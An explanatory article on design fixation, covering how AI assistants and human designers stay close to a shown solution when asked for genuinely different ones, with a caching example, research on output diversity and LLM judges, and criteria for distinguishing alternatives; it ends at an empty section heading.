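# Design fixation in AI assistants asked to propose genuinely different solutions

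## The request for a different solution, and how a language model answers it

Design fixation is the tendency to stay close to the features of a known solution when trying to produce a new one, usually without noticing. Psychologists and engineers have studied it in human designers, and *FocusGen* (2026), a paper on AI tools for visual design, notes that it affects both novices and experts. It is also a concern with AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). People often show an assistant an existing solution and ask for a different one. They may get real alternatives, small changes to the original, or weak options that make the original look good.

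### A slow page and five proposals

A developer runs an online shop whose product pages load slowly because every visit queries the database for the price, stock and description. To speed them up, the developer has added a cache, which stores query results for quick reuse. Microsoft's *Cache-Aside pattern* describes this arrangement and its main weakness, which is that cached data can't always stay consistent with the database. The usual protection is an expiry time. The example in antirez's *Cache-Aside Pattern (Lazy Loading)* keeps a record for 3,600 seconds, after which the application has to query the database again. The shop may therefore show an old price for up to an hour after a change. The developer pastes the code into an assistant and asks for three genuinely different approaches.

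Suppose the assistant proposes another cache product and a shorter expiry time. Both are variants, because they keep the main idea of the shown solution, which is to store query results and reuse them, and change only its details. The expiry time is a setting, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends values from a few seconds for fast-changing data such as comments up to hours or days. A variant doesn't answer the request for a different solution, but it can be good advice. AWS points out that a five-second expiry around an overloaded query takes only a few lines of code.

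A different reply might suggest building the pages in advance. Next.js' *How to implement Incremental Static Regeneration (ISR)*, a guide for a popular web framework, describes a site that prepares every page before anyone visits, serves the finished page, and makes a new version after the data changes. Most visits then trigger no query. The guide calls these pages "cached", so a strict reader could classify this as caching too, and the exact criteria of difference need their own section. Here it counts as an alternative, meaning a workable proposal with a different main idea, because it moves the work from when someone visits to when the data changes.

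Restructuring the queries is a clearer case. Django's *Database access optimization*, written for another web framework, advises developers to first find out which queries they run and what resources each one uses. A typical problem is running queries in a loop. For example, a page that lists forty products and then looks up each maker separately runs forty-one queries where one combined query would do. Once the developer fixes that, the shop may not need a cache.

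Another reply proposes, in one line, to rewrite the whole site in a faster programming language. This is not a variant of the cache, but the reply doesn't specify a language or an order of work, or give any reason to blame the language for a delay that the database causes. It is a strawman, a proposal based on a different idea but with too little detail to be a real competitor.

Rewriting a program in another language can work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used the AI model Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner had expected such a job to take a small team a full year. Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to map patterns from the old language to Rust, which became a written porting guide, and then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. Two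 separate instances of Claude reviewed each piece of new code, and the old test suite, with a million assertions, still applied. Sumner also had a specific reason to choose Rust, because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun had suffered from. A one-line suggestion to rewrite gives the developer with the slow shop no such reason, and none of the preparation or checking.

### From the code in the prompt to the words of the answer

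A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model uses its context to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, "including the response itself". In a conversation, each new turn normally starts from everything both sides have written so far.

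If c stands for the context at the moment of the request and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The developer's cache code is part of c, so it is an input to every factor, including the one for the last word of the third proposal. Each proposal also becomes an input to the ones after it. If the assistant first suggests another cache product, it writes its second suggestion with two caches already in the text. The formula doesn't specify how strongly this earlier text affects the next proposal, or whether it makes another cache more or less likely. The words "genuinely different" are also in c, and a model can learn from training to move away from what such a request rules out.

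A user who asks for "something other than my cache" puts the word "cache" into the context again. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested this sort of prohibition on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The study used 136 short prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment, and ran each with no mention of a target concept (such as a white bear), with an instruction to include it, and with an instruction not to mention it. The word never appeared under the prohibition, but the analysis excluded outputs that contained the forbidden concept, so that count may be too low. Text written under the prohibition was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never named it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. An instruction to include the concept had a much larger effect.

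Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, more directly measured the probability that the forbidden word comes next. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts with an instruction of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The word became more probable right after the instruction, especially when the intervening text was on a related topic. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound. The baseline was the same model after the longest intervening texts, so part of the rise may only reflect how recently the word had appeared. Neither experiment involved an engineering problem or a model close to today's best. They make it plausible that a model told not to use the cache keeps some tendency to propose it, but they don't show that naming the cache backfires.

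### Training and temperature

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes the stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

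Post-training makes an assistant respond to requests like "give me three different approaches", but it also narrows what the model tends to write. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through the stages of post-training, drawing 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The version that reasons before it answers ended with 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the version that answers directly ended with 34%. Variety in wording mostly held steady or grew. To the developer, this would look like several fluent answers that make the same recommendation in different words.

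Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which post-training also removes. In code, tuning can even increase useful variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which classifies what researchers mean by "diversity", cites work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote programs that varied less in wording and structure but more in useful ways, mainly because more of the programs worked. Karouzos and colleagues also compared separate answers to the same prompt, while the developer wants three proposals in one answer. A model could repeat itself across conversations and still propose distinct ideas within a single answer.

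Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at T = 1 the next token of a proposal is "cache" with probability 0.9 and "prebuild" with probability 0.1. At T = 2, the odds in favor of "cache" fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so "prebuild" comes up a quarter of the time. At T = 0.5, the odds rise to 81:1.

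Raising the temperature can make suggestions less repetitive, but it affects every token, including those that have to be right. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) varied the temperature of LLaMA3-8B from 0.25 to 1.5. The molecules grew more varied across the whole range, but above roughly 1.0 the model increasingly broke the constraints of the task. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at sensitive points in the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work finding that temperature cannot restore the variety that training removed.

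Many developers can no longer change the temperature anyway. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no such settings. Developers can still change the context by rewording the request or leaving out the cache code.

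### How software compares proposals

A person can read five proposals for fixing a slow page and tell which ones share an idea, but an experiment with thousands of answers needs a less laborious method. Most studies in this field use one of two tools.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat the lists as directions and usually measure the distance between them as one minus the cosine of the angle. Texts whose lists point the same way are at distance 0, and unrelated texts are near 1. In the Olmo 3 study, the average distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for the two finished versions. Every proposal for the slow page mentions pages, databases and speed, so the distance between a new expiry time and a restructured query may understate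 how different the ideas are.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the outputs together with a question, such as whether two proposals rest on the same main idea, and returns a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the method as a scalable, cheaper alternative to human raters that captures qualities word-matching scores miss. However, a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of two answers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 in 14.7%. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't expose this problem, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with very stable verdicts often had a severe bias towards one position. Anyone who asks a judge to compare the developer's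 cache with a rival proposal should therefore run both orders, because the cache would otherwise tend to come first every time.

### The exact question

The model's context contains a problem, a workable solution and an explicit request for some number of different solutions. How many of the model's proposals are alternatives, how many are variants and how many are strawmen? How does that mix compare with what the same model proposes when it sees the problem without the solution?

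The comparison is needed because caching is a standard answer to slow pages. A model that never received the developer's code might also suggest a cache, out of a habit learned in training, and removing the code from the prompt would not change that habit. Fixation on the shown solution is only the extra tendency to suggest a cache when the code is in the prompt. One way to look for it is to count the other ideas. If prebuilt pages and restructured queries appeared in most answers without the code but in few answers with it, the code would have made the model less likely to suggest them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may show such fixation-like behaviour despite the breadth of their training text, but its argument is theoretical, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

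Whether models can be creative is a separate question with its own tests. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) draws on benchmarks for creative writing, for combining concepts and for scientific ideas. The developer's request doesn't require that kind of creativity, and a model that writes excellent stories could still answer it with three caches. Prebuilt pages and better queries are both in the official documentation of widely used frameworks, so a model could suggest them without having an original idea.

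Whether people who use AI end up thinking alike is a separate question. *FocusGen* cites a finding by Doshi and Hauser that access to a language model improved individuals' creative work while making ideas more similar across users. If a hundred developers with slow pages all received the same two sound alternatives, they would become more uniform as a group, but each would still have received what they asked for.

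*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how existing mental models make some ideas easy to reach and leave others practically out of reach. A single developer who has just built a cache is in that position. The answer matters a good deal to this developer, who asks because other approaches don't come to mind and so will also find it hard to notice when the reply leaves them out. Three variants of the cache look like a choice, but each can still show a customer an old price. If the alternative is a strawman, such as a badly presented rewrite, the developer may reject it and conclude that the cache is better, though nobody has yet looked at the queries.

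## Design fixation in human designers

The experimental study of design fixation began in 1991 with David Jansson and Steven Smith's paper *Design fixation*. They defined fixation as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers come up with. *Studying design fixation with a computer based task* traces the concept to two effects psychologists already knew about. Functional fixedness is the failure to see a new use for a familiar object, and the Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep applying a method that has worked before. Jansson and Smith asked whether something similar happens in engineering design, where a problem has many acceptable answers.

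### The bicycle rack and the coffee cup

Jansson and Smith asked people, most of them engineering students, to design things such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Each participant worked alone from a written brief. Some also received a picture of an existing solution, as Crilly and Cardoso explain in *Where next for fixation* (2017). The rack brief, reproduced in *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, asked for a rack that is easy to mount and load, doesn't harm the bicycle or the car, and fits all kinds of bicycles and cars.

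The participants without a picture formed the control group. Jansson and Smith compared the two groups by counting specific features. An outline of their paper on a mind-mapping website, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists these features. For the rack, they counted designs that sat on top of the car, designs with suction cups and designs with railings for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they counted designs with straws, designs with mouthpieces and designs that would leak. The groups were small. In the measuring-cup experiment, 15 final-year mechanical engineering students were in the control group and 16 saw the example.

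Participants who saw the picture produced about as many designs as the control group, but more of their designs shared its features. The leaks are the strongest evidence of fixation, because a spill-proof cup that leaks fails the brief. A designer might copy a good feature deliberately but probably wouldn't choose a leak. Leahy, Daly and colleagues (2020), in *Design fixation from initial examples*, note that new designs often resembled the example even when the experimenters had pointed out its flaws. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, explain that researchers took the copied flaws as a sign that people were narrowing their search without knowing it.

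The effect was less general than this first paper suggested. *Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reports that early attempts to replicate it mostly failed. Purcell and colleagues then varied both the example and the designers' profession. They found clear fixation when designers from the original discipline saw the original picture. Designers from other disciplines showed no effect, and a different picture had no effect on anyone. Purcell and Gero later found that mechanical engineers fixated on the examples while industrial designers did not. One possible reason is that an example has more influence on people whose training has already taught them the principle behind it.

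### Fixation on one's own first idea

Leahy and colleagues doubted researchers' long-held assumption that people in the control group were free to explore, because a person who sees no example still has a first idea. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes their experiment, in which about 120 students designed a non-spill coffee cup or a car-mounted bicycle rack. Half saw an example solution, and the other half made an initial design of their own. Everyone then brainstormed alone for 30 minutes, and the researchers checked how closely the new concepts resembled the starting one.

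Students who began with their own design stayed closer to it than students given someone else's example stayed to that example. They also produced more concepts, so having more ideas did not mean they had searched more widely. Shanna Daly, one of the researchers, suggested that an example from someone else may motivate people to look for something new.

Another possible explanation for this result is that a student's first and fifth ideas come from the same knowledge and habits, while an outside example does not. The two ideas would then probably be alike even if the first had no influence on the fifth. An experimenter can't find out what a student would have designed without having had the first idea, but can delete that idea from a language model's context. On either explanation, the developer with the slow shop is badly placed to find an alternative alone, because the cache is the developer's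 own idea, whereas a colleague who looks at the same code sees someone else's idea.

### Experts and physical models

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from fixation. Jansson and Smith gave a similar exercise to 13 professional engineers from a large company and concluded that they fixated too. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (Fu, Sylcott and Das, 2019) cites a later experiment by Linsey and colleagues in which both students and experts fixated on an example. It also cites evidence that remedies that work for novices may not work equally well for experts.

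Expertise can cause fixation. In 1998 the psychologist Jennifer Wiley gave people word puzzles such as finding one word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on puzzles like this, because "plate" made them think of "home plate", which led them to the wrong word.

All of this evidence comes from short tasks. Crilly, who has interviewed designers at innovation consultancies, says in Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box* that little is known about how fixation occurs in professional projects, which have conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams. A professional may have months to notice a flaw such as a leak, and colleagues who will point it out.

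People seem to fixate less on an example when they work with a physical prototype, according to an experiment by Youmans that Fu and colleagues review. Viswanathan and Linsey argue that a physical model adds to the designer's mental picture of how a thing works. This would make sense for the coffee cup, since a person can draw a leaking cup without noticing the leak but will probably notice it when pouring in water.

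### Habit, blocked memories and borrowing

Psychologists have offered several explanations of fixation. The oldest evidence concerns habit. In experiments published in 1942, which *Idea fixation in design* discusses as a forerunner of the design studies, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice:

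127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people several problems in a row that could all be solved by the same long method. He then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much shorter. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without that practice usually found the short one. The long method didn't work on some problems. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, it gives 42, and many people who had practised it failed to see that 28 − 3 gives the answer.

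Habit can explain why an engineer returns to a familiar type of design, and perhaps why the students in the Michigan study stayed close to their own ideas. It explains Jansson and Smith's findings less well, because their participants had seen one picture briefly and had never practised with it.

A second line of research concerns a memory effect called part-list cuing. People who learn a list of words and then see some of them as reminders usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see no reminders. One explanation is that the reminders keep coming to mind and get in the way of the other words, much as "home" got in the way of "glass" for Wiley's baseball experts. If an example design has the same effect, people who see it should miss ideas they would otherwise have had.

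Vasconcelos and colleagues found that engineering students who saw an example bike design proposed fewer ideas for things other than bikes, but no more ideas for bikes. They asked first-year students at Cambridge how growing children could avoid needing a series of ever-larger bicycles. The 28 students who saw no example produced 40 ideas for bikes and 27 for something else. Five other groups of about the same size saw a sketch of a modular bike, with parts that people can swap as they grow. Each of these groups produced 31 to 36 bike ideas, but only two to seven other ideas.

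Part of this difference may come from the time it takes to draw. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues' *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2018) reanalysed three experiments. In two of them, people without an example recorded more ideas, many in words alone, while people who had seen a detailed sketch drew detailed sketches themselves. The students in the bicycle experiment had only ten minutes to record their ideas, so some may have had ideas they didn't have time to draw.

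Fu and colleagues cite work by Moss and others in which helpful hints were more effective after a first period of work than at the start. This also fits blocking, because after that first period people have already had their own ideas, and a hint can no longer get in the way of them.

The third explanation is unconscious borrowing, since people sometimes remember an idea but forget where it came from, and so take it for their own. The copied flaws suggest this, as does a study of patents by Koh and De Lessio, also in the review by Fu and colleagues. Their participants read patent documents in order to avoid infringing them, and could still fixate on what they had read. They had a good reason not to copy, so deliberate imitation is unlikely. But a designer could also know where a feature came from and fail to think of anything better, which would be closer to blocking.

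Brain scans haven't settled why designers fixate. Fu and colleagues scanned 20 engineering undergraduates while they worked on ten problems, five with an example sketch and five without. The students' designs showed fixation, and areas of the brain that process visual and spatial information were more active when students had a sketch. But someone who has just looked at a sketch might show this activity whether or not they fixate on it. More than one explanation could also be right, and different people may fixate for different reasons. For instance, Downie, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report that people who learn by remembering particular examples may fixate more than people who learn general rules.

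### Why telling people to avoid the example often fails

Telling people not to copy is the obvious remedy, but experiments on it have given conflicting results, which Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise. Yilmaz and others found that such an instruction reduced copying, while Jansson and Smith, and later Perttula and Sipilä, found that people copied anyway. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that warning people about an example's flaws wasn't enough, and that they had to tell people explicitly not to repeat those flaws.

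In 1993, Smith and others compared instructions more directly by telling one group that the examples restricted people's creativity and that their own ideas should be different. This group used as many features of the examples as a group that saw them without special instructions, and both used more than people who had seen no examples. The researchers concluded that people copied because they couldn't forget what they had seen, not because they thought they should copy. But the instruction was fairly mild, since it didn't forbid any particular feature.

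Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore used stricter wording in the bicycle experiment, which had 303 participants. Some students saw a sketch of the modular bike, others saw a sketch of a bike with telescoping parts, and a control group saw no sketch. Each sketch had one of four instructions above it, or none. Both sketches were compared against the same control group. The table shows the share of each group's ideas that contained at least one of five structural features of the sketch, such as an unusual frame or wheel, and the share that were bikes of any kind.

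| Instruction about the example's features | Modular bike: ideas with a feature | Modular bike: ideas that were bikes | Telescopic bike: ideas with a feature | Telescopic bike: ideas that were bikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example shown | 12% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| "Make sure you do not use" | 8% | 85% | 64% | 92% |
| "Avoid using" | 21% | 89% | 38% | 85% |
| No instruction | 11% | 90% | 36% | 86% |
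| "Consider using" | 44% | 95% | 64% | 84% |
| "Make sure you use" | 57% | 84% | 62% | 88% |

Students who were allowed or required to use the features did so far more often than students without an instruction. The bans had no reliable effect, as the researchers found no significant difference between the two discouraged groups and the group without an instruction. The figures for the telescopic bike, 64% under the strictest ban and 38% under the milder one, are therefore weak evidence that the strictest ban backfired.

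With the modular bike, though, students who received no instruction used its features in only 11% of their ideas, about as often as students who had never seen it, so a ban had almost nothing to reduce. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can't obey a ban on features. The stronger evidence is in the bike columns, where at least 85% of the discouraged students' ideas were still bikes, however strict the ban, compared with 60% in the control group. A student can leave out every forbidden part and still draw a bike. In the slow shop example, this would be like avoiding the expiry time and the brand of cache but proposing another cache.

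The wording around the sketch may have added to this. All the students who saw a sketch read that it was an example of how they should present their ideas, which may have suggested that the experimenters wanted bikes. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that the example can become part of how people understand the problem. A student who now thinks of the task as "make a bike that grows" won't consider anything else, even if particular features are banned. People may also overlook an instruction or read it differently than the experimenter meant.

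### What helps people get past an example

Some methods for reducing fixation give designers something to try instead of something to avoid. In the Michigan study, the students had a second 30-minute session with Design Heuristics, a set of prompts that each suggest a way to change or develop a design. Both groups fixated less in this session, but because both used the prompts, it's unclear how much of the change came from the prompts rather than the extra half hour of work. Students who have used up their obvious ideas might move further away from them without help.

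Another method is to teach people about fixation. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teaching the teams about fixation reduced it (p = 0.025; if the teaching had no effect, a difference at least this large would be expected about one time in forty). A creativity method called "Bad Ideas" made fixation worse. The sample was small, but this result suggests that a technique meant to encourage creativity can have the opposite effect.

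The designers Crilly interviewed knew various formal creativity methods, but according to Cambridge Network, the study found that the best protection against fixation was to reflect on earlier occasions when they had become fixated. This may be easier for a professional with many past projects than for a first-year student. The evidence also comes from interviews, in which people describe what they believe has helped them, and some episodes of fixation will have gone unnoticed.

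### When examples inspire

Designers need not avoid examples, despite the risk of fixation. People learn to design largely by looking at what others have made, and Vasconcelos and colleagues cite several experiments in which outside material helped people generate ideas. Whether an example helps or hinders depends largely on the example itself.

Agogué and colleagues studied this by asking people how to keep a hen's egg from breaking when it falls ten metres. Most people think of slowing the fall, cushioning the landing or protecting the egg. People who saw a common solution, a parachute, as an example produced less original ideas than people who saw no example. Another group saw an unusual example, an eagle trained to catch the egg in the air, and produced more original ideas. Howard and colleagues discuss this distinction between restrictive examples, which keep people within the usual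 solutions, and expansive ones, which lead them outside. By this standard, a cache is a restrictive example for a slow page, because it is one of the first things most developers would try.

The evidence is mixed on whether distant examples work better than nearby ones. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which examples from far outside the problem caused less fixation, another in which they didn't, and work by Chan and others in which nearby examples could be more useful as sources of analogies. They also cite a meta-analysis by Sio and others of 43 design studies, which found that the make-up of the examples and the way people encounter them both matter. Another study by Agogué and colleagues, from 2014, found that age and education also make a difference.

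In the bicycle experiment, students who saw the telescopic bike proposed fewer telescopic ideas, and more modular ones, than students who saw the modular bike. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that some students deliberately moved away from the main idea they had been shown. If so, the example both narrowed the search to bikes and pushed some students towards a different kind of bike.

A 2016 review by Vasconcelos and Crilly found that experimenters also present their examples in different ways. Some tell participants that the example is meant to help them, some call it a previous solution, and some use it only to show what a sketch should look like. Two studies can therefore use the same picture but give people different reasons to copy or ignore it.

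### Fixation or sensible reuse?

A designer who repeats a feature from an example may be fixated, but the feature may also be good, or so common that the designer would have used it anyway. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) raised the last possibility in *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of 16 senior mechanical engineering students. They asked whether people conform to examples without noticing, or whether experimenters tend to choose examples made of the ideas that come to mind most easily.

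In the bicycle experiment, the control group saw neither example bike, yet 36% of its ideas contained a feature of the telescopic bike and 12% contained a feature of the modular one. Without a control group, a researcher would have counted all such overlap as copying when designers had seen an example. The measured amount of fixation also depends on how much detail the researcher compares. A modular bike with modular pedals could match an example as a means of transport, as a bike, as a modular bike or as a bike with modular pedals.

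Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that copying is better evidence of fixation when people do it despite instructions not to, or perhaps without any guidance. People who have permission to copy may just be following instructions. Copied flaws are also good evidence, since few people would choose them. But neither test covers the most common case in practice, copying a sound feature that nobody has forbidden.

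The designer's state of mind also matters when judging fixation. Howard and colleagues distinguish people who follow an earlier design unconsciously, people who know they are stuck, and people who resist new ideas on purpose. Suppose two engineers both use suction cups on a bicycle rack. One has found that they hold better than straps on a smooth roof, while the other has never thought of straps. Their drawings could be identical, so counting suction cups would not distinguish the engineers. Some researchers therefore ask people to think aloud while they design, and note each reference to an earlier idea. This can show whether the second engineer considered straps, but it takes far more work than counting features.

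## What makes one solution genuinely different from another

Any two proposals share some features and differ in others, so the number of alternatives depends on which differences matter. Computer scientists face the same problem when they ask whether two programs use the same algorithm. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) rejects two simple tests. The first treats programs as the same whenever they give the same output, so a fast way to find the shortest network linking a set of points would be the same as trying every possible network. The second treats programs as the same only when their text matches exactly, so adding a comment would create a new one. The first test would leave the developer with the slow shop almost no alternatives, because nearly every working proposal produces the same page, while the second would count a renamed variable as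 an alternative.

### Levels of difference

Engineering design researchers look for an answer between these extremes. In *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003) sort ideas into a family tree with four levels: physical principle, working principle, embodiment (the concrete form of the thing) and detail, such as a dimension. They suggest weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1 for these levels, so that ideas count as most different when they rely on different physical principles.

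One example is a student competition to build a device that collects golf balls. One student's six designs all moved on wheels and scooped up the balls with some form of shovel. Another student also produced six designs, but each used a different principle for collecting the balls. The first student really had only one idea about how to collect the balls and varied its details.

Software has no physical principle in the usual sense, so a newer version of the tree fits the slow page better. In *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026) put the objective at the top, followed by principle, embodiment and detail. To find the principle, an evaluator completes the sentence "An idea could achieve the objective by ...". If the objective is a car windshield without ice, the principles include removing the ice,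 melting it and preventing it from forming. An ice scraper is an embodiment of the first principle. A hand-warming mitten attached to the scraper is a detail, because removing it still leaves a scraper.

Here is the developer's cache on these levels, with a proposal that departs from it at each one:

| Level | The developer's cache | A proposal that departs from it here |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Product pages load quickly | None, since all proposals share the objective |
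| Principle | Reuse the results of earlier queries | Combine forty-one queries into one |
| Embodiment | A separate cache server | A cache in the web server's own memory |
| Detail | Records expire after 3,600 seconds | Records expire after 60 seconds |

The table makes the classification look more clear-cut than it is. Prebuilt pages differ in principle from the cache if the cache's principle is "reuse the results of earlier queries", but not if it is "keep finished work and serve it again". If the principle is as broad as "do less work at each visit", even the combined query belongs with the cache. Sorensen and colleagues admit that the line between embodiment and detail is partly subjective, and the same is true one level up. The levels still help locate a disagreement, because two people who argue about prebuilt pages can see that they have worded the principle differently.

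The wording of the objective also affects which solutions count. If the objective is "fewer database queries", a faster database server is not a solution. If it is "product pages load quickly", a faster server counts, but the shop could also stop showing the stock level on the product page and check it only when the customer pays. That removes a lookup instead of speeding it up, and a developer who thinks of the task as fixing the database would probably not consider it.

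### Where one idea ends and another begins

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no exact rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", even in mathematics, where one can write out every step of a method. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats. For 30 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid subtracted repeatedly instead of dividing. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. The nearest multiple of 18 to 30 is 36, which is 6 away, and 18 is a multiple of 6, so this version reaches the answer sooner. The intermediate numbers and running times differ, yet mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm.

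Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose. They describe two ways to chain a pair of programs so that the second works on the output of the first. One stores the whole intermediate result, which is fast but uses a lot of memory. The other recomputes each character when it is needed, which saves memory but takes much longer. This difference can determine whether the program runs at all on a small device, but may be only an implementation detail on a large computer. People's interests also affect their judgement. Blass and colleagues expect the inventor of an algorithm to be more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are the same. Similarly, a developer may think a colleague's proposal is just the old cache, while the colleague considers it new.

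A series of small changes can also turn one idea into another. The sorting method quicksort picks one element and separates the rest into smaller and larger ones. A common refinement picks the median of three elements, and few people would call that a new algorithm, even with five elements instead of three. But if the number grows until it covers the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting, and the result no longer looks like quicksort. Similarly, the developer of the slow shop could store query results, then finished parts of the page, then whole pages, then refresh those pages before they expire, and finally build them before anyone visits. No single change seems to introduce a new idea, but together they turn the cache into prebuilt pages.

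Small edits can connect any two programs that do the same job. One can paste the second program into the first as an inactive comment, character by character, and then make a small change so that the second runs instead of the first. Doubrovinski tries to define a distance between programs that excludes this shortcut, by allowing only rewriting rules that would preserve the behaviour of every program. A general rule for swapping the active code with the comment isn't allowed, because in some programs the two do different things. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the most complex rule needed to get from one to the other, on the route that keeps this as low as possible. The definition is exact, but Doubrovinski proves that, for any function with infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate the distance even roughly.

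Researchers who ask LLM judges to group mathematical solutions use looser rules. The instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) group two proofs together if they reach the result "for the same essential mathematical reason", whatever their style or order of steps. A shared setup isn't enough if the decisive later step differs. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) treats the difference between substitution and elimination, two ways to solve simultaneous equations, as insignificant, but it treats coordinates and vectors as different approaches to a geometry problem. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) treats listing every case and using a counting formula as different approaches too.

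These rules work well on school and competition problems, where experts know the usual methods by name. They are harder to apply when experts disagree about what is essential. For example, Euclid used simple arithmetic to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and Hillel Furstenberg later proved it in the language of topology, the study of continuity and shape. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) reports that the two are the same proof when judged by what they compute. It recommends describing the difference between proofs at several levels instead of giving one verdict, much as the design researchers do with ideas.

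*Not All Proofs Are Equal* requires that a judge's verdict on two proofs not depend on which other proofs are in the batch. This rule also helps when a series of small changes connects two different solutions. For the slow page, it means comparing each proposal directly with the developer's cache. Otherwise, a reply that included all the steps between the cache and prebuilt pages could make prebuilt pages look like a variant of the cache.

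### The five CreativeMath criteria

Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, had to define difference for a task very close to the developer's request. Their benchmark, CreativeMath, shows a model a competition problem with one or more known solutions and asks for a new one. After consulting several mathematicians, they settled on five criteria, under which two solutions can count as distinct if:

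1. their methods are fundamentally different, such as algebra and geometry;
2. their intermediate steps differ significantly, even if the result is the same;
3. they rely on different assumptions or conditions;
4. one applies to a broader class of problems than the other;
5. one is much simpler or more complex than the other.

As worded, meeting any one criterion is enough to make two solutions different. The first corresponds to a difference in principle and separates the cache from the combined query. The second would split Euclid's algorithm into several methods. The third is sometimes useful, because prebuilt pages rely on the assumption that all visitors can see the same page, which doesn't hold for a shop with personal prices. But a longer expiry time also relies on a new assumption, that customers can tolerate older prices. Under the fourth, a cache that handles every query on the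 site would be distinct from one that handles only product queries.

The fifth criterion lets in the most variants. A cache spread over twelve servers is far more complex than a few lines that keep results in memory, but both store query results and reuse them. A model could meet this criterion by shortening or padding the solution it was shown. The criterion makes more sense in competition mathematics, where a solution that takes three lines instead of thirty often uses a new idea. In software, a shorter solution may simply leave out error handling.

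Ye, Gu and colleagues showed models solutions and asked for new ones, with the criteria for novelty included in the prompt. LLM judges then applied a rephrased version of the same criteria. The resulting counts of novel solutions may therefore include some that a stricter reader would call variants.

### Difference for the user and for the task

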